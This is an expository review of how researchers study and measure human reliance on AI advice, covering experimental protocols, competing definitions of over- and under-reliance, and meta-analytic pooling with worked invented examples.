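# Replication and Cumulative Evidence in Research on Human Reliance on AI Advice

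## How reliance on AI advice is studied and how results are combined

Research on human reliance on AI advice examines what people do with a recommendation from an AI system or algorithm when the final decision remains theirs. Most studies are controlled experiments. The practical question behind them is whether a person should check each recommendation when, for example, a hospital buys software that reads X-rays or a bank buys software that scores loan applications. Checking takes time and money, and it improves decisions only if the person catches enough of the software's mistakes to make up for the correct answers they reject.

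Experiments differ on whether people working with an AI do better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a study that found both results. When participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. The researchers also had people from the same pool identify birds in photographs, using the same interface and an AI that was also 73% accurate. On that task, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI's help 90%. A manager who knew only one of these results could make the wrong decision about whether to keep human review for the other task.

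Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. In both tasks people did better with the AI than without it, which researchers call augmentation. The combination of person and AI also beat the AI alone, a result they call synergy, only in the bird task. An article that reports augmentation can seem to support having a human check the AI, even where the AI would have done better alone.

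### A typical experiment

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked whether several AI advisers help more than one. Their condition with a single adviser is close to the standard design. They recruited adults through Lancers, a crowdsourcing platform, and gave each one of three prediction tasks. In the income task, participants read a profile of seven facts about a person, including age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, and predict whether that person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The profiles come from US census data from around 1994, so the researchers know the right answer.

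Participants first pass a short quiz on the rules and work through three practice cases, after which they see the correct answers. They then complete 50 main cases. In each, they make a prediction and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the AI's prediction with a short explanation in ordinary language, and must identify the features the AI highlighted to show that they read it. Finally, they keep or revise their prediction and rate their confidence again. The session takes about 50 minutes, and participants are paid $5.50.

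The AI in this experiment is a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by a series of questions about their features. Tsuchiya and Baba picked only trees that got exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%) right. Participants' own first predictions were right 64% of the time on average across the three tasks. The AI and the participants were similarly accurate by design, and each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

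Studies differ in whether participants' pay depends on how well they do. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) describe a payoff that depends on performance as the usual consequence for participants in laboratory research on advice. Participants paid a flat fee have less reason to weigh each recommendation and may click through the task.

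Study participants are seldom the people who would check AI advice in practice. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 71 articles and found that 47 recruited participants on crowdworker marketplaces and nine used domain experts. The hospital in the opening example will therefore find plenty of evidence about AI advice, but little of it about radiologists.

### The judge-advisor system

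The sequence of first answer, advice and final answer is older than research on AI advice. It comes from the judge-advisor system, a set-up in which one person (the "judge") must decide and another can only recommend. Researchers usually cite Sniezek and Buckley (1995), *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, as its origin. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, reviewed the early studies, and Kämmer and colleagues reviewed 143 articles published between 2006 and 2020. In the typical laboratory study they describe, participants answer quantitative questions, see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers, and give a revised estimate.

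Replacing the anonymous peer with an algorithm was a small change. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of 120 articles, takes its categories directly from the reviews of human advice. It covers only AI that advises and leaves the decision to a person, so it excludes systems that act on their own until someone overrides them.

Research on advice from humans had already found both of the errors that now worry designers of AI systems. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports that judges sometimes discount a human advisor's suggestions inappropriately and sometimes rely too much on poor ones. Studies of AI advice also share the older research's limits. Kämmer and colleagues note that participants mostly have no say in whether they receive advice, decide within minutes, and have no past or future relationship with the advisor. A loan officer who has used the same scoring software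 for three years knows things about it that no participant can learn in a 50-minute session.

### Sequential and concurrent protocols

The experiment described above follows a sequential protocol, in which the participant decides first, then sees the advice and may revise the decision. In a concurrent protocol, the advice appears together with the task and the participant decides once. Eckhardt and colleagues, who call these the two-stage and single-stage approaches, counted 36 articles with a sequential protocol and 35 with a concurrent one.

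The sequential protocol records participants' answers before and after they see the advice, which shows what the advice changed. In the income task with one adviser, final answers matched the AI's in 86% of cases, but participants who had initially disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only 54% of the time. These two averages imply that roughly 70% of answers already agreed with the AI before participants saw its prediction, so the 86% alone would overstate their reliance on it. A concurrent version of the experiment would have produced only the 86% figure, with no way to distinguish participants who followed the AI from those who reached the same answer alone.

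Researchers who use the concurrent protocol therefore also need decisions made without the AI, either on similar cases or by a similar group of people. Comparing the two sets of decisions gives the average effect of the advice on accuracy but does not show which individual decisions the advice changed.

The concurrent protocol is more realistic. Software in a clinic or a bank usually shows its recommendation straight away, and few employers would require staff to write down an opinion first. Eckhardt and colleagues call the trade-off between the two protocols the precision-realism tension. Having to commit to a first answer may also change how a person treats the advice. *Thinking Twice* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 130 participants, people performed better when they attempted the task before turning to a generative AI than when they had its help from the start. If committing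 first does change how people treat advice, the sequential protocol partly alters the behaviour it is meant to measure, and its results may not carry over to workplaces that skip the first answer.

Both labels cover a variety of designs. In some concurrent designs the participant can only accept or reject the recommendation, in others the participant delegates the case to the AI, and in others the AI's choice takes effect unless the participant intervenes. Eckhardt and colleagues found no study that compared these versions with one another.

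### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, as when a loan officer turns down a sound applicant because the software mistakenly predicted a default. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning of a fracture. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and following only the right advice. For example, an editor removes a review that the software correctly marked as fake and keeps a genuine one that it marked by mistake.

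All three terms refer to behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and people's trust in a system does not always match their reliance on it. Eckhardt and colleagues give the example of a judge who has had a bad experience with a program that predicts reoffending and distrusts it, but still bases sentences on its output because there is no alternative or because doing so shifts the responsibility.

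Participants can avoid one of the errors without telling good advice from bad, by committing more of the other. If an adviser got 35 of 50 cases right, a participant who copied every recommendation would never under-rely, but would accept all 15 wrong ones and score 70%. A participant with the average first-answer accuracy who ignored every recommendation would never over-rely and would score 64%. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje et al. (2026) found a similar trade-off when they delayed the AI's input and showed it selectively. Over-reliance fell, but users also disregarded correct advice more often.

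Appropriate reliance could improve accuracy considerably. If a person is right 64% of the time, an AI is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, at least one of them will be right in about 89% of cases. Someone who always knew which to believe would therefore score about 89%. People and algorithms often fail on the same hard cases, so the real maximum is lower. Still, final accuracy with one adviser in Tsuchiya and Baba's income task was about 71%, barely above what participants would have scored by copying the AI.

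### Reproduction and replication

A single experiment with a few dozen people per group can give a misleading result. Researchers can check the result in several ways, which differ in what they can show.

Reproducing an analysis means recomputing the results from the original data. Tsuchiya and Baba report that participants with three AI advisers scored about 74% in the income task, significantly more than the 71% with one. An independent analyst could check whether the data produce those figures and whether the difference holds under other reasonable choices, such as keeping the 17 people whom the researchers excluded for careless answering. These checks can reveal coding mistakes and conclusions that depend on particular analysis choices. They can't show how other people would behave, because they use data from the same participants.

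A direct replication repeats the study on new participants with methods as close as possible to the original, including the same profiles, decision trees, quiz and pay. If the advantage of three advisers appears again, chance becomes a poor explanation for it. If it does not appear, the original result may have been a fluke, or the replication may have been too small to detect the effect. The participants may also have changed, which is a bigger problem in this field than in most. People's experience of AI changes from year to year, so participants in an exact copy of a 2018 experiment may understand the words "an algorithm predicts" differently from the original participants.

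The groups in that income task had about 30 people each. At that size, the difference between two group means has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of about 0.26 standard deviations. Two exact copies of such an experiment, with the same true effect, would differ on average by about 0.3 standard deviations through chance alone. So a direct replication generally needs many more participants than the original had.

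A conceptual replication tests the same claim with different tasks, measures or people. Tsuchiya and Baba included one in their own study. Three advisers also beat one when participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. When the task was to predict whether defendants would reoffend, the number of advisers made no significant difference. This does not show that panels of AIs are no help in criminal justice, because the groups were small. A significant result on one task and a non-significant result on another are also not evidence that the two effects differ, and the researchers would have to test that difference directly.

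A successful conceptual replication extends a claim to a new task. A failed one could mean either that the claim is false or that it doesn't apply to that task. If a field runs only conceptual replications, a false claim can therefore survive for a long time, because researchers can attribute each failure to the change in task. Direct replications are less interesting to run, but their failures are harder to explain away.

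### Pooling studies in a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies. It first puts them on a common scale, because one study may report the percentage of correct answers and another the error in dollars. The scale is usually an effect size such as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group means in units of their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. If people with the AI average 72% correct, people without it average 66%, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference is 0.6 standard deviations. The correction multiplies this by 1 − 3/(4d − 1), where d is the number of participants minus two. With 20 people in each group, the factor is 0.98 and g is 0.59.

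Studies can differ in many ways even when their results are expressed on a common scale. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments on doctors, crowdworkers and students, some of which measured accuracy on as many as 500 images and some on as few as 15. The scale also depends on how much participants vary. Because g divides the gain by the standard deviation, the same six-point gain gives a larger g among participants of similar ability than among participants of mixed ability.

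The second step is to take a weighted average of the studies' results. Each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, so more precise studies count for more. For example, a study with a standard error of 0.1 has a weight of 100, while one with a standard error of 0.2 has a weight of 25.

These weights are right if every study estimates the same true effect. Hardly anyone believes this of research on AI advice, because tasks, participants and AI systems vary so much. A random-effects model instead assumes that true effects differ from study to study, and it estimates the mean and spread of their distribution. Meta-analysts call this variation in true effects heterogeneity. The model adds the variance of the true effects to each study's sampling variance before computing the weights. This makes the weights more equal, especially when true effects differ a lot, because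 even a huge experiment samples only one effect from the distribution.

Many experiments contribute several effects, one for each condition. Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 370 effects from 106 experiments. Effects from the same experiment tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence. A three-level model accounts for this by estimating variation within and between experiments separately.

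### An invented example with three studies

Three studies test whether the AI with a human check does better than the AI alone. A positive effect means it does. Each study has a standard error of 0.1, which requires roughly 200 people per group.

| Study | Effect | Weight | Distance from pooled effect | Weight × squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | 100 | −0.57 | 32.1 |
| B | 0.0 | 100 | +0.03 | 0.1 |
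| C | +0.5 | 100 | +0.53 | 28.4 |
| Pooled | −0.03 | | | Q = 60.7 |

The pooled effect is about −0.03. If all three studies shared one true effect, its 95% confidence interval would run from −0.15 to +0.08, and readers could mistake this for fairly strong evidence that human checks make no difference.

The last column shows why that would be a mistake. Its sum, Q, measures how far the studies scatter around the pooled effect relative to their standard errors. If chance were the only source of scatter, Q would average the number of studies minus one, which is 2 here, but it is 60.7. I², the share of the observed variation that goes beyond chance, is (60.7 − 2)/60.7, or about 97%. Real meta-analyses in this field have similar values, and Vaccaro and colleagues report 97.7% for synergy.

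I² is a share, so it does not give the size of the differences. If the same three effects had come from small studies with standard errors of 0.5, Q would be 2.4 and I² about 18%, because chance alone could then explain most of the scatter. The between-study standard deviation, usually written τ (tau), measures the size of the differences. The variance of the three effects is 0.303, of which sampling error accounts for 0.010, and the square root of the remaining 0.293 is about 0.54. True effects in this invented field therefore typically lie about half a standard deviation from their mean. The average of −0.03 happens to be close to the effect in study B but is far from those in A and C. It hides what a reader most needs to know, that the human check did real harm in one study and real good in another.

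Including τ in the calculation widens the confidence interval for the mean to between −0.66 and +0.59. Someone about to introduce a human check, however, wants the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting will probably fall. If the mean and τ were known exactly, this interval would run from about −1.1 to +1.0. But three studies give only imprecise estimates of both, and the standard formula, which allows for this, gives an interval from about −8 to +8, too wide to forecast the effect in a fourth study.

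### Moderators and missing studies

A moderator is a study feature that predicts how large the effect is, and one might explain why studies A and C differ. Perhaps the AI was far better than the participants in A but worse than them in C; Vaccaro and colleagues did find that pattern in their data. Meta-analysts test such ideas by regressing the effects on the features of the studies. Three studies are too few for this, because A and C will also differ in task, payment, country and year, and any of these fits equally well. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten studies per moderator. Even with a hundred studies, the features are not randomly assigned. If most medical experiments use experts and most income-prediction experiments use crowdworkers, a regression may show an effect of the task that is actually due to the type of participant.

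Meta-analyses can also be distorted by publication bias, which arises when striking results are more likely to be published than dull ones. Small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, so if nonsignificant results go unpublished, the published small studies will show larger effects than the big ones. Analysts look for this pattern by plotting effects against their standard errors, though real differences between small and large studies can also make the plot lopsided. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, and argued that any bias would favour reports of gains from combining people with AI, whereas their average for synergy was negative. This is a reasonable defence of their result, but it applies less well to studies of whether people prefer or avoid algorithms, where a surprising finding in either direction is publishable. Favouring surprising findings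 in both directions would leave the average roughly unchanged and exaggerate the spread.

Vaccaro and colleagues also say that researchers' choice of what to study may be biased. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in their data, a person made the final decision after receiving input from an algorithm. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned some sub-tasks to the AI and others to people in advance. Correcting for publication bias cannot provide the missing results for arrangements that researchers rarely test.

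## How reliance is measured, and why the measures disagree

Studies of reliance often use the same word for different quantities. Meta-analysts can convert percentages and dollar errors to a common scale, but no conversion resolves a difference in definition. "Over-reliance" alone has at least three formulas, and researchers who applied them to the same data could disagree about whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common.

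### One hundred invented decisions

Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions under a sequential protocol. Their first answers are right in 60 cases, and the AI's advice is right in 80.

- In 50 cases both are right, and people keep their answer.
- In 30 cases the person is wrong and the AI right, and people switch in 18 of them.
- In 10 cases the person is right and the AI wrong, and people switch in five of them.
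- In 10 cases both are wrong, and nobody changes.

The table scores this set by the main measures for decisions that are either right or wrong.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | right final answers ÷ all decisions | 73/100 | 73% |
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions | 83/100 | 83% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 23/40 | 57.5% |
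| Accuracy after initial disagreement | right final answers among initial disagreements ÷ initial disagreements | 23/40 | 57.5% |
| Over-reliance (all wrong advice) | wrong final answers after wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice | 15/20 | 75% |
| Over-reliance (disagreements only) | right first answers given up for wrong advice ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 5/10 | 50% |
| Under-reliance (all right advice) | wrong final answers after right advice ÷ all right advice | 12/80 | 15% |
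| Under-reliance (disagreements only) | wrong first answers kept against right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | 12/30 | 40% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | 18/30 | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 5/10 | 50% |

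### Agreement and switching

In 60 of the 83 cases of agreement, people had given the AI's answer before seeing it, so the agreement fraction of 83% overstates reliance, as the 86% did in Tsuchiya and Baba's income task. The switch fraction excludes these cases. For the same reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) measures appropriate reliance only in cases where the person's initial answer differed from the AI's.

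The switch fraction leaves out cases where the AI agrees with a person's first answer, but people can also rely on advice that agrees with them. Someone unsure of a first answer may stop checking once the AI confirms it. This may have happened in the 10 cases where both were wrong.

Neither fraction depends on which answer was right. Accuracy after initial disagreement does, and it equals the switch fraction here only because people happened to keep five of their 10 right answers when the advice was wrong and give up the other five. If they had given up eight, the switch fraction would have risen to 65% and accuracy after initial disagreement would have fallen to 50%.

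### Weight of advice

When answers are numbers, researchers usually compute the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) applies this formula to estimates of an applicant's chance of admission. A participant who starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. One who ignores the AI has a weight of 0, and one who adopts its estimate has a weight of 1.

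If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Researchers generally drop these cases, which removes every instance where the AI confirmed the participant's estimate. The weight can also fall below 0 or above 1. A participant who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and ends at 70% has a weight of 1.5, and one who instead moves down to 35% has a weight of −0.25.

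The weight of advice can become extreme when the advice is close to the first estimate. A participant who starts at 59%, sees advice of 60% and then drops to 55% has a weight of −4. If nine other answers each have a weight of 0.5, the average of all ten is 0.05. The average rises to 0.45 if the researcher sets negative values to zero, and to 0.5 if the researcher drops them. Readers can't compare a paper's average with others unless the paper reports how it treated negative values.

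The weight of advice also doesn't measure accuracy. Moving an estimate from 40% to 50% is exactly right if the true figure is 50%, too small a change if it is 60%, and harmful if it is 40%. A study that finds a higher weight for an algorithm's advice than for a person's has shown that the algorithm had more influence, but it needs a separate measure to show that this influence improved people's judgement.

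For yes-or-no answers coded as 0 and 1, the weight is 1 if the person switches to the AI's answer, 0 if they keep their own, and undefined if the two already agreed. Its average in the invented set is 0.575, the same as the switch fraction.

### What over-reliance is a share of

Eckhardt and colleagues describe two definitions of over-reliance. Under the broader one, a person over-relies whenever their final answer follows wrong advice. Under the narrower one, the person must also have started with the right answer. The invented set contains 10 cases in which both the person and the AI were wrong from the start. Only the broader definition counts these cases, and including them raises the measured rate of over-reliance from 50% to 75%.

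Counting all advice has the opposite effect on under-reliance, which falls from 40% to 15% because the count now includes the 50 cases in which the person already agreed with the correct advice. People then appear to over-rely five times as much as they under-rely, although the two rates are close when only disagreements are counted.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure appropriate reliance, gives a third version, which divides both errors by the total number of initial disagreements. This reverses the order, with over-reliance at 5/40, or 12.5%, and under-reliance at 12/40, or 30%.

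The choice of measure should depend on what the reader wants to know. A hospital that wants to know how many of the software's mistakes get past its staff needs the 75% figure, because it cares about every missed fracture, including those the radiologist would have missed alone. A researcher studying whether bad advice changes people's minds needs the 50% figure. The 12.5% figure is the share of conflicts that ended with the person being misled, and it will fall if the AI improves, even if people remain just as easy to mislead.

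### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed RAIR and RSR in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) to measure separately how well people take good advice and how well they resist bad advice. Both measures use only cases where a person's initial answer differs from the AI's advice. In those cases, RAIR is 100% minus the under-reliance rate and RSR is 100% minus the over-reliance rate, so reporting all four figures gives no more information than reporting RAIR and RSR alone.

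A participant who never switches gets a perfect RSR, and one who always switches gets a perfect RAIR, so either measure alone can be perfect without any judgement. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, therefore presents appropriateness of reliance as the pair of values. Their sum gives a quick check of whether people can tell when to switch. If a person switches in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of who is right, the two values sum to about 100%. In the invented set they sum to 110%. People switched 60% of the time when switching was right and 50% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference only slightly.

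In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from two AI models, one trained on equal numbers of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. Average RSR was 0.75 with the dengue-heavy model and 0.58 with the balanced one, so the dengue-heavy model would look better if only RSR were reported. But RAIR was 0.12 with the dengue-heavy model and 0.55 with the balanced one, which brings the sums of the two measures to 0.87 and 1.13. With the dengue-heavy model, participants abandoned right answers in about 25% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and corrected their own mistakes in only 12% of those where it was right.

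An intervention can also improve one measure while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin and Salim (2024) found that RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed features (99% confidence interval). RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than without any explanation (95% confidence interval). These comparisons suggest that people followed the AI more in general, though the intervals are too wide to show whether the gain in RAIR was larger than the loss in RSR.

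RSR is also hard to measure precisely. In a session with 16 cases and an AI that is right 75% of the time, a participant sees four wrong recommendations. If the participant's first answers are right 60% of the time, RSR is calculated from only two or three decisions. von Felten and colleagues avoided this problem by showing 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model. Their models had classified 82% and 73% of test cases correctly, but participants saw an AI that was right half the time. Someone who learns to distrust such an adviser is reacting sensibly to what they saw, and may treat a more accurate one differently.

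### Eight patterns and three views

In a yes-or-no task, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible patterns. Raees and Papangelis compare how three approaches label these patterns. The first, which they call the traditional view, is based on the advice and the final answer. The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues. The dominance view, from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), concerns whether the technology's influence on the person helps or harms.

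| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases in the set | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 50 | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |
| right | right | wrong | 0 | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | 18 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
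| wrong | right | wrong | 12 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 5 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 5 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |

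The row with 18 cases could mislead anyone who reads across these literatures. A person who takes good advice shows "appropriate reliance" under the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view. In the second label, "over-reliance" means that the AI's answer prevailed over the person's own, and it implies no mistake.

Casolin and Salim note that the dominance view uses odds ratios instead of proportions. In the invented set, the odds of a right answer are 60 to 40, or 1.5, before the advice and 73 to 27, or about 2.7, after it, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.8. The number of right answers rises from 60 to 73, a factor of only about 1.2, not 1.8. An administrator deciding whether to buy the software would probably find the plain percentages easier to use.

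### Self-reported trust

Researchers often ask participants how much they trusted the AI or relied on it. Questionnaires are easy to run and work with any task, including those without a right answer, but participants' answers match their behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' ratings of their own reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

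Participants in that study who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. Ratings can therefore help explain how people use a system, but they can't replace a behavioural measure. A single rating at the end of a session covers both right and wrong recommendations, so someone who followed all the good advice and someone who followed all the bad advice could both report that they relied on the system.

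### What recent studies report

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for work published since 2018 and kept 22 of 729 results. All 22 report at least one behavioural measure that depends on whether the advice was right. Ten take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

Final accuracy is the most common measure, reported in 16 studies. Thirteen studies report an over-reliance rate, ten report RAIR, nine report RSR, and eight report an under-reliance rate. Eight report the agreement fraction. The review's text also counts eight that report the switch fraction, but its appendix lists only seven. Five report accuracy after initial disagreement, and one uses the weight of advice. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these measures are more common in the field than these counts suggest.

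According to the appendix, only two of the 22 studies report both an over-reliance rate and RAIR, so a meta-analyst who wanted to pool one measure across all 22 would have to go back to the original data for many of them. The studies also measure over-reliance more often than under-reliance. This is a weakness when researchers test remedies, because a warning that makes people reject all advice will look successful in a study that measures only over-reliance.

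Of the 22 studies, 20 used a sequential protocol and four a concurrent one, with some using both. The two protocols were almost equally common in the larger collection that Eckhardt and colleagues reviewed. This difference is expected, since RAIR and RSR require a first answer. Twenty studies recruited lay people or crowdworkers, and the average sample was 309 people (SD = 274). Seven simulated the AI, which lets researchers choose which recommendations are wrong, but invented errors may be easier or harder to notice than those of a working system.

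Some formulas in this literature are misprinted, so it helps to test one on an example before copying it. Raees and Papangelis invert the formula for weight of advice, so a participant who moves a quarter of the way toward the advice would score 4 instead of 0.25. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions of RAIR and RSR correctly in words but labels both formulas RAIR.

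### How often people follow advice and how well they choose

In the invented set, people with the AI's help are right 73% of the time, and the AI alone is right 80%. They would have done better by always following the AI, which suggests under-reliance. Yet of the 27 wrong final answers, 15 followed wrong advice and only 12 rejected right advice, which suggests over-reliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point to this contradiction in published studies and trace it to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which they argue mixes up how often a person follows the AI with how well the person chooses when to follow it.

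They define the reliance level as the probability that the person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. In the invented set this is 57.5%. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, knows the expected payoff of each, and picks the one with the higher payoff. A person who follows the AI more often than this ideal over-relies, and one who follows it less often under-relies.

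The calculation takes four steps. Suppose each right answer earns one point and the available information is enough to tell every case apart.

1. Always following the better of the two recommenders, here the AI, earns 80 points. This is the baseline.
2. The ideal decision-maker earns 90, because only the 10 cases in which both are wrong are beyond rescue. Combining the person and the AI can therefore add at most 10 points. The ideal follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, or 75%, so people at 57.5% under-rely.
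3. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI in exactly 23 disagreements, as people did, would choose 23 of the 30 in which it was right, and would earn 50 + 23 + 10 = 83.
4. People earned 73. Of the 17 points they lost against the ideal, seven came from following the AI too seldom and 10 from following it in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues call these the reliance loss and the discrimination loss. They divide both by the most that combining could add, which gives 0.7 and 1.0 here. Separating the two losses helps in choosing a remedy. If people follow the AI too rarely in general, telling them how accurate it is may be enough, but if they follow it in the wrong cases, they need help judging individual cases.

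"Appropriate" has a narrower meaning here than usual. A person who followed the AI in 30 disagreements would have an appropriate reliance level even if those 30 included all 10 of the AI's mistakes. The discrimination loss would measure the harm from following those mistakes.

The assumption that every case can be told apart is generous. If nothing about the cases helped to distinguish them, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time. People would still under-rely, but combining human and AI judgments would add nothing to the 80 points. Real tasks lie between these extremes, and Guo and colleagues compute an upper and a lower bound for the ideal. For the upper bound, they assume the ideal decision-maker could have foreseen every outcome in the data. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and test the resulting policy on held-out data.

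Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI outperformed people so consistently that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from having both opinions. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to testing whether people and the AI could complement each other. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw a heatmap of important words, but a smaller discrimination loss.

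The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), included questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers suspected that explanations had not helped because they led people to rely too much on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a designer who tried to reduce reliance in general would have been addressing the smaller problem.

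In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants estimated the probability that a defendant would be rearrested and also made a yes-or-no prediction. They did better on the probabilities. A study that records only the yes-or-no answer can therefore understate what people know, and counting right and wrong answers would not reveal the understatement.

Guo and colleagues' approach takes more work than a simple ratio. Researchers need to know each participant's own answer, set a payoff for every outcome, and estimate what an ideal decision-maker could have learned from the cases. They can then say how much each problem reduces accuracy.

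### Reliance and decision quality

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers wrongly conflate people's reliance on AI with the quality of their decisions. They consider yes-or-no decisions in concurrent designs and measure reliance as adherence, the share of recommendations a person accepts, which is the same as the agreement fraction.

Their basic example has 10 recommendations, seven of them right. A person who accepts seven scores 100% if all seven are right, but 80%, 60% or 40% if one, two or three of them are wrong. The amount of reliance is the same in all four cases.

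Different patterns of reliance can also produce the same accuracy, which matters more for testing remedies. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who accept half of its advice at random, which makes their decisions 50% accurate. One kind of explanation lowers adherence to 30%, and all the advice people accept is correct. Another raises adherence to 90%, but all the advice they still reject is correct. Both raise accuracy to 60%. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would rate the two explanations equally good, although the first made people selective and the second made them compliant.

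Adherence also limits how accurate people's decisions can be. If an AI is right 80% of the time, people who accept less than 60% of its advice will do worse than the AI alone, however well they choose which advice to accept. This threshold rises with the AI's accuracy, reaching 80% for an AI that is right 90% of the time.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest thinking of over-reliance as adherence above the AI's accuracy. In the invented set, adherence is 83% and the AI is right 80% of the time, so people over-rely by this measure. By Guo and colleagues' definition, the same people under-rely. The results conflict because Schoeffer and colleagues count all 60 cases of initial agreement as adherence, including the 10 in which both the person and the AI were wrong, while Guo and colleagues leave all 60 out. If one abstract reports over-reliance and another reports under-reliance, the participants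 in the two studies may still have behaved the same way.

Schoeffer and colleagues measure how well people choose when to follow the AI by comparing their final accuracy with the best and worst possible at the same level of adherence. If people follow an AI that is right 80% of the time in 83% of cases, their accuracy can range from 63% to 97%. The quality score is 0 at the bottom of this range and 1 at the top. People in the invented set, whose final accuracy is 73%, score (73 − 63)/(97 − 63), or about 0.29.

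The AI's accuracy is part of the formula for the score, so their claim that the score is independent of accuracy, and therefore comparable across studies, is too strong. Someone who accepted 83% of the advice at random would score 0.2 on average with this AI, but 0.4 with one that is right 60% of the time. The 0.29 is therefore slightly better than random acceptance with this AI, but would be worse than random acceptance with the weaker one.

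Good decisions also depend on which mistakes the person and the AI make. Suppose the AI were right in 20 of the 40 disagreements in the invented set and the person were right in the other 20. Each would then be right 70% of the time alone. If people responded to advice as before, with a RAIR of 60% and an RSR of 50%, they would get 50 + 12 + 10 = 72 answers right. They would now do better than either the AI or people alone, which meta-analysts pool as synergy, even though they had become no better at judging advice.

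### When "appropriate reliance" means accuracy

Some researchers still use "appropriate reliance" to mean final accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. An AI gave them advice based on photographs and technical specifications, and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the overall advice. Others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, an explanation, or both.

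Mishra and colleagues score each trial as appropriate reliance if the final answer is right, and they note that in a yes-or-no task this is the same as team performance. By this measure, appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with the overall advice alone to 66.9% with both additions. A participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%.

In their own breakdown, the share of right advice that participants accepted rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice hardly changed, going from about 12 percentage points to about 13. Participants' accuracy improved because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right.

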